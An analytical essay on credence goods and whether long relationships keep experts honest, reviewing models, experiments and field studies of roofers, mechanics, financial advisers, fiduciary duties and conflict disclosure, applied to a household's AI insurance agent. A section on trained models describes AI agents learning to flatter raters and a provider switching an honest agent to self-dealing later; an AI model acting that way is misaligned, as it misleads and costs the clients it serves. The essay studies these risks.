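Clients of credence goods can test an expert without judging the work, by rejecting the advice and seeing what happens. Fong, Liu and Meng (2022) show in *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets* that this can keep an expert honest, but always with some loss.

Suppose a town has only one roofer. Forty percent of leaking roofs have a serious fault, which will cost the owner $1,000 if nobody repairs it. The rest have a minor fault, which will cost her $100 if nobody repairs it. A repair costs the roofer $600 for a serious fault and $500 for a minor one, so only serious faults are worth fixing. Either repair leaves the roof sound, so the owner can't tell which fault it had. If she refuses the repair, she finds out, and in the model so does everyone else.

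If the roofer is patient enough, his most profitable course is to charge $1,000 and recommend the repair only for serious faults. At that price an owner with a serious fault loses as much by accepting as by refusing, so she is willing to refuse occasionally. A lie then has some chance of coming to light, and if it does, the roofer loses all his future customers. Fong, Liu and Meng (2018), in the working-paper version, derive the share of recommendations that owners must accept to keep him honest:

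1 − [(1 − d)/(d·a)] × [(L − c + e)/(L − c)].

Here d is the discount factor, a is the probability of a serious fault, L is the loss it causes, c is the cost of repairing it, and e is the amount the roofer saves when the fault is minor. With these figures, owners accept 65 percent of recommendations when d is 0.90, about 94 percent when it is 0.98, and about 97 percent when it is 0.99.

The share never reaches 100 percent, however patient the roofer is. If owners always accepted, no lie could be discovered and he would recommend the repair to everyone. Some serious faults therefore go unrepaired even though the roofer is telling the truth. When customers can judge the work afterwards, as with an experience good, the same model reaches the ideal outcome once the seller is patient enough. A moderately patient roofer may do better by abandoning honesty. He then charges a lower price and overtreats,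 repairing every roof whatever its fault.

The parents could test their agent in the same way by declining some of its recommendations. This would work quite well for a boiler service or a roof repair. It would work badly for flood cover, because the model relies on the loss appearing soon after the refusal. The parents would learn nothing by declining cover in a dry year, and if a flood came, they could have to pay for repairs to the ground floor themselves.

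A second opinion is a cheaper way to test an expert's honesty. In the 2018 version, when several experts compete and searching costs little, owners sometimes check a recommendation with another expert, and conflicting advice exposes a liar. Every serious fault gets repaired, so the market is more efficient, but it is also less honest. If every expert told the truth, nobody would pay for a second opinion, so a little lying has to persist to make checking worthwhile.

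*Using Customer Service to Build Clients' Trust* (Fong, Hu and colleagues, 2020) finds that clients accept more recommendations for serious treatment if the expert adds customer service that is wasteful in itself. The service helps only when it comes with the serious recommendation, probably because the extra cost makes a false recommendation less profitable. An agent that is pleasant all the time therefore doesn't give its clients the same assurance that its recommendations are honest.

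### What decides which force wins

In most of these models, the damage occurs because clients don't learn the truth soon enough. Morris notes that if an adviser could prove afterwards what she had known, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. The way clients learn the truth also matters. Wolitzky describes a 2013 model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm invests in its quality and clients learn about that quality from occasional events. If the events are breakdowns that expose poor quality, firms with good reputations keep investing because they have the most to lose, while firms with bad reputations give up. If the events are breakthroughs that prove high quality, the firms with the best reputations slack off. Insurance is closer to the breakdown case, since a rejected claim reveals a bad policy and a quiet year reveals little. This favours a provider with a good reputation,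 as long as its clients make claims often enough for failures to show.

A sudden jump in stakes invites betrayal, as with the heating system, but stakes can also grow gradually. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) study a person who knows the facts and must decide how much to tell a possibly biased decision maker. A household deciding how much to tell its agent is in a similar position. They find that when the potential conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement starts with small decisions and moves to bigger ones, so that a biased party always has more to gain by waiting. A larger conflict calls for a smaller start and faster growth. For the parents, this might mean raising the agent's spending limit in steps instead of moving straight from phone bills to a heating system. This doesn't protect the last and largest decision, because a biased agent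 then has nothing to gain by waiting.

Advice from a rival agent helps because it exposes bad recommendations without requiring the client to give up advice altogether. It helps less if both agents run on the same underlying model, since they may agree because they share a bias.

A client's freedom to leave makes a provider fear for its reputation, but it also frightens the honest mechanic into the wrong repair. Clients who find leaving expensive face a different risk. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models experts who sell a cheap remedy for a serious problem, knowing that it will fail and that the client will come back for the expensive one because returning costs less than finding someone new. The paper also finds that clients can end up worse off as the share of honest experts rises, because clients then accept advice more readily and dishonest experts take advantage.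 Undertreatment becomes less common when experts can see a client's earlier diagnoses, which is a reason for the household to want records it can take to another agent.

### When the adviser is a trained model

Nearly all the advisers in these models look ahead, giving up something now to influence what the client believes later. A provider can do that, but a trained AI model that doesn't plan for its reputation is closer to what Ely and colleagues call a committed type, a player that follows a fixed rule regardless of how doing so affects its reputation.

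Such a model has no incentive of its own to refuse small commissions while it waits for a large one. The provider could still produce Sobel's pattern by running an honest agent for four years and then changing its standing instructions or replacing the model. Training alone may also produce a fixed rule that treats a $9,000 purchase differently from a $90 one, in which case a clean record on small purchases is weak evidence about large ones.

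Replacing the AI model also affects the client's side. In an economic model by Mailath and Samuelson that Wolitzky covers, a firm has a lasting reason to work hard only if there is some chance each period that its type has changed. Otherwise, a long good record becomes so secure that the firm can safely slack off. If the type changes every period, clients learn nothing from the record and the incentive disappears again. By analogy, occasional AI model updates could keep clients watchful and the provider careful, while constant updates would make a five-year record nearly useless.

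A fixed rule could even prevent the mechanic's problem. With the figures used above, customers would always come if they thought it more than 20 percent likely that the mechanic was committed to making the right repair every time. Ely and colleagues show that a small chance isn't enough. A provider would therefore have to convince clients that its model recommends the expensive policy when they need it and only then. Training could undermine this if the people who rate answers mark down anything that looks like upselling, because the model would learn to avoid recommending the expensive policy even if it had no concern for its reputation.

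Flattery requires the least planning. A model trained on people's ratings can learn to agree with them even if they don't enjoy being agreed with. Raters who can't check an answer are in the mother's position and can reasonably treat agreement as a sign of quality.

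## Experiments and field records: how human professionals treat repeat clients

Researchers have tested these theories in laboratories, where volunteers play experts and clients for money, and in the field, using undercover customers and company records. Most find that repeat business has only a modest effect on honesty, and that the effect tends to appear more in prices than in the quality of service.

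### A laboratory market for repairs

Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large experiment on credence goods, with 936 students. In each group of eight, four students played sellers and four played buyers for 16 rounds. In every round, each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and cured only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and cured both kinds. A cure was worth 10 points to the buyer, and 4 points equaled one euro.

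The seller first posted a price for each treatment. The buyer, who didn't know which problem he had, then decided whether to trade. If he declined, both sides received 1.6 points. If he traded, the seller learned what he needed, then chose which treatment to provide and which of the two prices to charge. Afterwards the buyer could work out from his earnings what he had paid and whether the treatment had worked, but if it had, he couldn't tell whether he had needed the expensive one.

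Standard theory predicts that nobody will trade in this market. A selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points on average. A buyer who expects it will pay at most 3, because he can get 1.6 points by staying out and prices are whole numbers. At a price of 3 the seller earns only 1 point, which is less than she would get by staying out.

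Buyers traded 45 percent of the time and averaged 1.00 point a round, less than they would have earned by never trading. Yet 27 percent of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, though nothing forced them to.

The experiment then added four conditions, separately and in every combination. Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that worked. Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the treatment she had given. Under reputation, buyers could recognise sellers and remember their own dealings with them. Under competition, buyers could compare the prices of all four sellers and choose one. The table shows what happened to buyers in six of the sixteen versions.

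| Condition | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Buyers' average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 0.75 |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 1.21 |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 0.94 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | impossible | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 75% | 2.12 |

Liability helped buyers most. Sellers still overcharged, and the average price rose from 7.08 to 7.77 points, but buyers earned twice as much because every treatment worked.

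Verifiability had almost no effect, which theory had not predicted. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had earlier suggested that motorists ask to see the replaced parts, but the 2011 paper concedes, "somewhat ironically", that such proof is no effective remedy. The sellers' prices help explain why. The most common pair was 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At those prices the seller earned 4 points from the cheap treatment and only 2 from the expensive one, so even with honest billing she earned more by undertreating. An itemised statement from the household's agent would have the same weakness, because it would prove which policy the agent bought but not whether it was the one the parents needed.

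The reputation condition, which is closest to a continuing relationship, produced discouraging results. Buyers traded more often and sellers overcharged less, but undertreatment did not fall. Sellers' average earnings rose from 2.69 to 3.21 points, while buyers gained nothing. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may even harm customers by making them too trusting.

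Only overcharging fell, possibly because it was the smaller temptation. When sellers had reputations to protect, billing for the expensive treatment brought in about 2.5 extra points, whereas giving the cheap treatment instead of the expensive one saved 4. The self-enforcement condition predicts this pattern if a buyer's future business was worth something between those two amounts.

But that future business was worth little. The computer assigned buyers to sellers at random, so a buyer met any one seller about four times in 16 rounds and could not reward an honest seller by returning. Everyone also knew when the game would end. These conditions make the experiment a severe test of reputation, since a real client who can stay or leave has more influence.

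In other ways the game was easier on buyers than real life would be. Buyers learned at once when a treatment had failed, whereas the parents may have to wait years for a flood to find out. Sellers could never recognise buyers, so they couldn't tell which ones complained. A household's agent remembers its client at least as well as the client remembers the agent, and this experiment can't show how a seller would use such a memory.

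Undertreatment and overcharging both became slightly more common as the rounds passed, which Dulleck and colleagues read as a sign that some sellers were learning to exploit their position. Letting buyers recognise sellers did not noticeably change either trend.

Without liability, the most encouraging result came from combining the other three conditions, so that sellers had to bill honestly and buyers could recognise them and choose among them. Undertreatment was 36 percent, compared with 60 percent under verifiability alone, and buyers averaged 2.59 points. Overtreatment rose from 5 to 19 percent, but buyers still did much better overall. An itemised statement may therefore be more useful to a household that keeps its old statements and is willing to switch.

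### Competition, second opinions and promises

Competition on its own lowered prices and increased trade but did not reduce cheating. Undertreatment rose from 53 to 73 percent. Kerschbamer and Sutter call this rise significant in their 2017 survey of credence-goods experiments, but it was not significant in the original paper's tests, so it could be due to chance.

Price competition may also weaken the motive to protect a reputation. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment by Mimra and colleagues that compared sellers who set their own prices with sellers whose prices were fixed. Undertreatment and overcharging were more common when sellers competed on price. Lower prices made a returning customer less profitable (the problem of a small v in the self-enforcement condition), and customers who had been cheated were more willing to go back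 to a cheap seller.

Both reputation and competition work much better when clients can judge quality afterwards. In *Competition Fosters Trust*, Huck, Ruchala and Tyran studied a market for experience goods, where buyers always find out whether the seller cheated. Making sellers identifiable quadrupled the gains from trade, though only to a third of what was possible. Adding competition almost eliminated the trust problem. Dulleck and colleagues think their own results may differ because a good reputation is worth more when buyers detect all cheating.

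Clients can sometimes test an expert's honesty by refusing the advice, as the owners of leaking roofs did in the model by Fong and colleagues. *Experts, trust and competition* (Gerlach and Li, 2022) studies this option in a model and an experiment. Buyers learned afterwards whether the quality they had chosen was sufficient, so a buyer who rejected a recommendation for the high-quality product could find out whether it had been honest. When there was only one seller, even endlessly repeated dealings did not build trust. When sellers competed, their recommendations were somewhat informative, and buyers sometimes followed them. Second opinions further increased honesty and trust.

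This model is more pessimistic about a lone expert than that of Fong and colleagues, in which a patient roofer can stay honest, but a long relationship does not produce trust by itself in either model. The household would probably benefit more from asking a second agent to quote for the flood cover than from spending another year with the first.

Laboratory evidence gives less support to the fear that reputation makes honest experts behave badly. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment by Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) in which long-lived sellers, both friendly and unfriendly, met a series of one-time customers. Reputation helped less than theory predicts, but there was almost no sign of the collapse that closes the garage in Ely and Välimäki's model. However, a computer played part of the market and passed on information more smoothly than real customers do, so a milder form of the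 problem could still exist in practice.

Some experts keep their word even when they have nothing to gain. In Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2010), *Guilt from Promise-Breaking and Trust in Markets for Expert Services*, an expert could make a promise to a client. The client then chose how much to pay to deal with the expert, who then decided what to provide and what to charge. Most experts promised to treat the client well, and those who made this promise behaved better. Their promises also had more effect on their behavior when the client had paid more.

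*Shaping beliefs in experimental markets for expert services* (Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2013) proposes guilt as the explanation. In its theory, an expert feels guilty if he believes he is giving the client less than she expects, and he knows that a promise raises her expectations. This suggests that a long relationship could make a human adviser more honest, regardless of future income, because years of goodwill also raise expectations. But the experiment used fresh promises between strangers, so it can't show whether guilt lasts for years or wears off. The explanation also applies poorly to the household's agent. The provider's managers may have promised loyalty in an advertisement, but they don't choose the family's insurance and will never meet the family.

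A drawback of all these experiments is that most of the sellers were students playing for a few euros. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a check by Beck and colleagues (2014), who had 96 car mechanics play the game designed by Dulleck and colleagues and compared them with 140 students. As with the students, liability helped and verifiability did not. The mechanics were more likely to overtreat, perhaps out of professional habit, but the gap closed over more rounds. This makes it more plausible that the main results apply to professionals, although the mechanics had no real customers to lose.

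### Undercover customers

Schneider (2012) tested whether real garages treat customers differently when they can expect repeat business. As Kerschbamer and Sutter describe the study, an undercover researcher made 91 visits with a car that had a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail-light. On some visits he said he was moving away, and he had packing boxes in the back of the car. On others he gave a home address near the garage and said he was looking for a regular mechanic. Each time he asked for a thorough inspection, a recommendation and a price.

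The service was poor for both kinds of customer. Mechanics made completely unnecessary repairs in about 30 percent of cases and missed at least one planted defect in about 80 percent. The prospect of repeat business had no detectable effect on the recommendations, the repair prices or the quality of the diagnosis. It did lower the diagnosis fee, which averaged $37.70 for the supposed regular and $59.75 for the customer who was leaving town.

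According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Schneider thinks mechanics compete for regulars through the fee because customers can see it easily. The household's provider could do the same, offering a low subscription price and prompt service but taking no more care over the flood exclusions than it would for a stranger.

Schneider's study has three important limits. A missed tail-light may reflect carelessness rather than dishonesty, and a mechanic who lacks skill can't do better work just because he hopes for future business. The sample was also small. If the visits were split evenly between the two roles, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points in the rate of unnecessary repairs, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit for regulars. Finally, every visit was a first visit, so Schneider tested the promise of a relationship, which a mechanic had little reason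 to believe, rather than an existing one.

German evidence is slightly more favourable to reputation. Rasch and Waibel, whose work Kerschbamer and Sutter also cover, used the German Automobile Association's undercover tests of 134 garages. Overcharging was rare, at 4.5 percent, but more common at garages within 1.5 kilometres of a motorway exit, which probably see more stranded drivers who will never return. It was also more common at garages in financial trouble, which fits the theory that a firm with a doubtful future has less to gain from repeat customers. Garage locations were not random, so those near motorways may differ in other ways too.

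Repeat business can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2001) studied California's mandatory vehicle emission inspections and found that motorists were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Firms that failed fewer cars overall also attracted more customers. An inspector who wants regular customers therefore has a reason to pass cars that should fail, though a customer's return doesn't show whether the pass was deserved. The motorist may be happy with an undeserved pass, because much of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people. A client who hears only good news from an insurance agent, by contrast, also bears the loss.

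What experts know about a client also affects how they treat that client. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment in Athens in which undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides. They travelled the same routes in groups of three at nearly the same time, with one acting as a local, one as a Greek from out of town and one as a foreigner. Drivers took both kinds of outsider on longer detours than the local. They overcharged foreigners, who were unlikely to know the tariff, on 23 percent of rides, compared with 6 percent for Greeks. The drivers seem to have cheated each passenger in ways that passenger was unlikely to notice.

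Computer repairers similarly took advantage when customers hinted that they wouldn't mind the cost. Undercover customers took computers with the same easily diagnosed memory fault to 61 Austrian shops. The average price was €70 when they asked only for a bill and €129 when they added that they needed it for an insurance claim. About two-thirds of the difference came from inflated working time, and the rest from unnecessary parts and repairs.

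Neither study involved repeat dealings, and the sellers had only a single remark or an accent to go on. If one sentence about insurance can raise a bill by 80 percent, the household's five years of records could be very valuable to a provider that wanted to overcharge. However, most taxi drivers did not overcharge even foreigners, whom they would never see again.

### Financial advisers: conflicts and sincere mistakes

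Financial advice resembles the household's insurance more closely than a car repair does, because bad results can take years to appear and the client may blame the market. Product providers also often pay the adviser. Anagol and colleagues (2017) audited insurance agents in India and found rates of suitable recommendations as low as 5 percent. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that the agents commonly recommended products that paid them higher commissions.

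Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to financial advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that profited the adviser, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others ran against the adviser's interests, including a well-diversified portfolio of low-fee index funds. Advisers failed to correct clients' mistakes and often reinforced the profitable ones. They encouraged return-chasing and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had sensible, low-fee portfolios.

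This looks like the combination of flattery and self-dealing that the theory predicts. The adviser tells a client who wants to chase returns that she is right, and earns more. But advisers were willing to contradict clients who arrived with good portfolios, so the wish to please can't be the whole explanation. The audit doesn't show whether the advisers believed what they said, or how they treat clients they have served for ten years.

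*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) used Canadian records to compare the advice that advisers gave with how they invested their own money. The 2018 working-paper version covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers' own funds charged an average of 2.43 percent a year, slightly more than the 2.36 percent their clients paid, which suggests that the advisers did not recommend expensive funds only for the commission. Both groups traded often and chased returns, and after costs both fell about 3 percent a year short of comparable passive investments. Over ten years, a shortfall of that size leaves an investor with roughly a quarter less money.

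Advisers kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, so Linnainmaa and colleagues reject the explanation that they bought bad funds to persuade clients to do the same. Clients also couldn't see an adviser's portfolio unless he showed it to them. The advice did influence clients, however. When an adviser died or retired, his clients' behaviour changed after they moved to a new one, which let the researchers separate the adviser's influence from the clients' own tastes.

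These results complicate the test for telling honest error from self-dealing over many renewals. Independent honest errors scatter in different directions, but a belief shared by a whole profession pushes every recommendation the same way, and in this case that way also earned the professionals more money. A pattern of expensive advice is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, though the client's loss is the same either way.

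The prospect of losing clients did not correct these beliefs. The advisers, who worked much like franchisees, earned no salary and depended on attracting and keeping clients. Those with more than 100 clients had a 98.9 percent chance of remaining in business each year. Clients evidently couldn't recognise the poor performance or did not hold it against the adviser. A continuing relationship gives an adviser a reason to offer advice that he and his client both think is good, which doesn't help the client if both are wrong.

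Linnainmaa and colleagues do not dismiss conflicts of interest. Commissions may still drive some advisers, and other firms or countries may differ. They also note that a firm could profit by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive products. This is unlikely to explain their findings because the advisers in their sample were too independent, but the provider of an AI agent could easily use a similar strategy. It could test several versions of its model and release the one whose recommendations earned the most, without instructing any of them to favour a seller.

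### Misconduct on the record

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, examined the public disciplinary files of every financial adviser registered in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. To exclude unproven accusations, they counted only six of the 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including regulatory offences and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour. Seven percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and the median settlement was $40,000.

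Misconduct was heavily concentrated. Roughly a third of the advisers with records were repeat offenders according to the paper's abstract, or about a quarter according to its introduction. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. This held when they were compared with colleagues at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time, so a few bad branches don't fully explain the pattern.

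Firms often punished misconduct, but other firms hired many of the advisers who lost their jobs. About half of the advisers who offended in a given year had lost their jobs by the next, and 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Roughly 72 of every 100 offenders therefore either kept their jobs or were soon advising clients at another firm. Those who changed firms tended to move to ones that paid less and already employed more people with misconduct records. At some firms more than one adviser in seven had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

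Anyone can look up these records, so their weak effect is surprising. The earlier calculation with 1,000 households assumed that all of a provider's clients would leave if its secret commission became public. Egan and colleagues suggest that many investors don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Their finding that misconduct is more common at firms that serve retail investors, and in counties with older and less educated populations, supports this explanation. They conclude that some firms may specialise in misconduct and serve unsophisticated clients, while others use a clean reputation to win clients who check. If the market for AI agents divided in the same way, loyal providers would be little help to a household that didn't know how to find one.

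Recorded misconduct is only part of the total. A customer dispute enters these figures only if a client notices a loss, suspects the adviser, complains and wins. The expensive funds in the Canadian study would mostly never lead to a recorded dispute. The 7 percent figure is therefore not the share of advisers who have cheated, and it may be especially misleading about long relationships. A client who has trusted the same adviser for 20 years may check less and hesitate to complain, so long relationships could produce fewer disputes even if misconduct is no less common in them.

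### Does a longer relationship help?

None of the studies described so far followed a client and an expert through a long relationship to see whether honesty rose or fell. Research on the length of such relationships comes mainly from medicine and marketing, and it measures other things, such as survival or how clients use advice.

In medicine, longer relationships between patients and doctors are associated with better outcomes. Sandvik and colleagues (2022), in *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality, acute hospitalisation, and use of out-of-hours care*, used records on about 4.5 million Norwegians. Patients who had kept the same family doctor for more than 15 years had about 25 percent lower odds of dying during the year studied, and 28 percent lower odds of an emergency hospital admission, than patients in their first year with a doctor. The differences grew steadily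 with the length of the relationship. An earlier review by Pereira Gray and colleagues (2018), *Continuity of care with doctors*, found lower mortality with greater continuity in 18 of 22 studies.

These are large differences, but doctors and patients were not paired at random. People with unsettled lives change doctors more often and may also be in worse health, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this. If the benefit is real, a good part of it probably comes from the doctor's knowledge of the patient. A doctor who has seen a patient for 15 years knows which symptoms are new, just as the household's agent knows about the father's heart condition when it buys travel insurance. The mortality figures don't show whether a familiar doctor is also more candid, or less inclined to recommend a profitable treatment.

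Marketing researchers have studied the harms of long client relationships as well as the benefits. Grayson and Ambler (1999), in *The Dark Side of Long-Term Relationships in Marketing Services*, surveyed clients of advertising agencies. Earlier work had suggested that trust does less good in long relationships, perhaps because the client comes to think the agency has gone stale or is taking advantage of her. Grayson and Ambler confirmed that long and short relationships work differently, but had much less success identifying the cause. The survey relied on clients' perceptions, so it could not detect exploitation that clients hadn't noticed.

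Selection also complicates any comparison between old and new clients. Suppose half of all households start with a good agent and half with a bad one, and no agent ever improves. Each year, 10 percent of those with a good agent leave, as do 30 percent of those with a bad one. After five years, 59 percent of the first group and 17 percent of the second remain, so 78 percent of the surviving relationships involve a good agent. A researcher who compared these with new relationships would find much better service in the older ones, even though no agent had improved.

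Selection of this kind is still useful to a client if people leave bad agents more often than good ones, because a relationship that has survived is then more likely to be a good one. People probably do this with hotel bookings. With flood cover, they would leave good and bad agents at similar rates in dry years, so a five-year relationship would be no more likely than a new one to involve a good agent. If clients also leave agents who give them unwelcome advice, as Hubbard's motorists left inspectors who failed their cars, the longest relationships could involve more flattery than others.

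## What safeguards the professions use, and whether they work

A long relationship doesn't reliably keep an expert honest, so the professions add rules against particular abuses. Trustees may not buy the trust's property, solicitors keep clients' money in separate accounts, and audit partners hand over a client after a fixed number of years. Most of these rules are far older than any attempt to test them, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

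### Conflicts of interest and secret profits

Fiduciary law has two strict rules against disloyalty. The no-conflict rule bars a representative from acting where its own interests, or another client's, could conflict with the client's. The no-profit rule bars the representative from keeping anything it gains through its position.

The English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726) shows how strict the no-profit rule is. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. Although the child could not have had the lease, the court made the trustee hand it over along with the profits, because letting trustees keep such leases would give them a reason to welcome a landlord's refusal.

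Courts treat secret commissions similarly. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), an agent negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for €211.5 million and took €10 million from the seller without the buyers' informed consent. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the commission belonged to the buyers, who did not have to prove that they had overpaid. If the same rule covered the household's provider, the parents would need to prove only that an insurer had paid the provider, which is much easier than proving that another policy would have been better.

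Having to return the money is a weak deterrent by itself, because cheats give back only what they gained, and only if they are caught. In the earlier example, where the household noticed cheating one time in twenty, the provider was better off refusing secret commissions below $24.50. If it also had to return any commission the household discovered, that limit would rise only to about $25.79. Having to pay ten times the discovered commission would raise it to $49.

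A client can waive either rule by giving informed consent, which means agreeing after learning the relevant facts. In *Moore v Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had used a patient's cells to develop a valuable cell line. California's Supreme Court held that doctors who seek consent to treatment must first reveal any financial or research interest that might affect their judgement. Some conflicts are so serious that consent isn't enough. For example, a lawyer can't represent both sides in the same lawsuit, even if both agree.

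The best evidence on whether such duties improve advice comes from American annuities, which are retirement contracts sold by insurers. Courts in some states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty, and courts in others do not. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compares sales in neighbouring counties on either side of these states' borders, where clients should be fairly similar. Registered investment advisers owe the duty in every state, so their sales helped to check for other differences across the border. The duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities that clients bought by about 0.25 percentage points a year. For a client with $100,000, earning 5 percent instead of 4.75 percent adds about $3,800 over ten years.

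The duty might have made bad advice more expensive to give, because clients could sue, or it might simply have added fixed costs that drove some firms out of the market. Bhattacharya and colleagues find that it did both. Driving firms out doesn't necessarily improve advice, and it leaves clients with fewer firms to choose from. In the paper's simulations, making the duty stricter kept improving the quality of advice, though that result depends on the model rather than on evidence from a state that tried it.

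Brokers also seem to respond to the prospect of a fiduciary duty. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them. Insurers usually paid brokers more for selling expensive annuities, and sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the US Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary standard for brokers in 2016, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 percent. A court struck the rule down in 2018. This is weaker evidence than a comparison across a border, because other things in the market were changing over the same period.

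### Disclosing a conflict

Disclosure is a milder remedy that leaves the conflict in place but warns the client about it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes it.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value. Clients read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and then made their own estimate. Clients and some advisers earned more when the client's estimate was accurate. Other advisers earned more when it was too high, and some of their clients saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid.

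| Average per round | Shared interests | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice more biased. The suggestions rose by $4, but clients discounted them by only about $2.50 more. Clients' estimates also became more scattered, which is why their errors grew even though their average estimate was almost exactly right. The fall in clients' earnings was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

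The advisers' behaviour has two likely explanations, which *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) calls strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. An adviser who expects the client to discount the advice may exaggerate it to compensate. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience, the moral licensing effect, because a client who has been warned seems responsible for what happens next.

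The coin experiment had some weaknesses. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice could happen to be closer to the truth. Clients also received advice from a randomly chosen adviser in each round. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* objects that nothing in the experiment penalized dishonesty, whereas real advisers may fear losing future business.

A second experiment, reported in Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, dealt with part of this objection. In it, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses. Each client kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and from the third round both learned the true price of the previous house. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who shared their client's interests suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. The same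 pattern appeared in every round, so neither the stable pairing nor the feedback removed it, although four rounds is a very short relationship.

Sah later repeated the house experiment and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made clients' own estimates higher or less accurate. But when Sah combined the results with those of the original study, clients were financially worse off with disclosure.

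Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In an experiment by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Advisers who earned a reward if the client took the worse lottery usually recommended it. About 52 percent of clients followed the advice when they didn't know about the reward, compared with 81 percent when the adviser told them. These clients trusted the advice less but felt awkward denying the adviser a reward. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, add that clients may not want to look distrustful, and that they feel less pressure when they can leave quietly or find another excuse. In the lottery experiments, compliance dropped to about half when a third party disclosed the conflict or when clients could change their minds after the adviser had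 gone.

Several experiments have found that disclosing conflicts of interest can reduce bias in advice. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that bias fell when disclosure was combined with a penalty that clients could impose on advisers. Koch and Schmidt got a similar result when clients received feedback and advisers could build reputations. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought they were expected to put clients first, but increased it where they thought they were expected to look after themselves.

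Cain and Banker doubt that these results carry over to real advice. In the experiments by Koch and Schmidt and by Church and Kuang, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so anyone who went outside it was lying. Church and Kuang also penalized every bad adviser whose client had asked for the penalty, whether or not the client had spotted the lie. Real clients can rarely prove that an adviser lied. A doctor who takes money from a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, and the household's agent could defend almost any choice of home policy by pointing to something in the small print.

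A hospital trial suggests that clear disclosure may have little effect. Rose and colleagues (2021) worked with just over 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic and sent some of them a letter before their appointment if their doctor had industry ties worth $20,000 or more. The letter came from the hospital, which should have reduced the awkwardness. Afterwards, 57 percent of those patients knew about the conflict, but they trusted their doctors as much as other patients did. They also kept their appointments just as often, though people who are ill can't easily look for another doctor.

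Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) note in *Designing Loyalty* that an AI agent's clients may never see the options it rejected. Disclosure may still influence a representative before it gives any advice. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers sometimes turned down conflicts of interest so they could report having none. A provider that had to show the parents every commission might decide some were not worth taking.

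### Commissions and other ways to pay

A commission gives a representative a direct stake in the client's choice. Suppose the $1,400 home policy pays the household's provider a 15 percent commission and the $1,250 policy pays 5 percent. The provider earns $210 if the agent picks the first and $62.50 if it picks the second. If the provider were barred from taking money from insurers and charged the household a fixed fee, it would earn the same amount whichever policy the agent picked. Advisers who accept payment only from their clients call themselves fee-only.

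Fee-only advice still involves conflicts of interest. An adviser who charges by the hour has a reason to work slowly. One who charges 1 percent of a client's investments each year loses $1,000 a year if the client withdraws $100,000 to pay off a mortgage.

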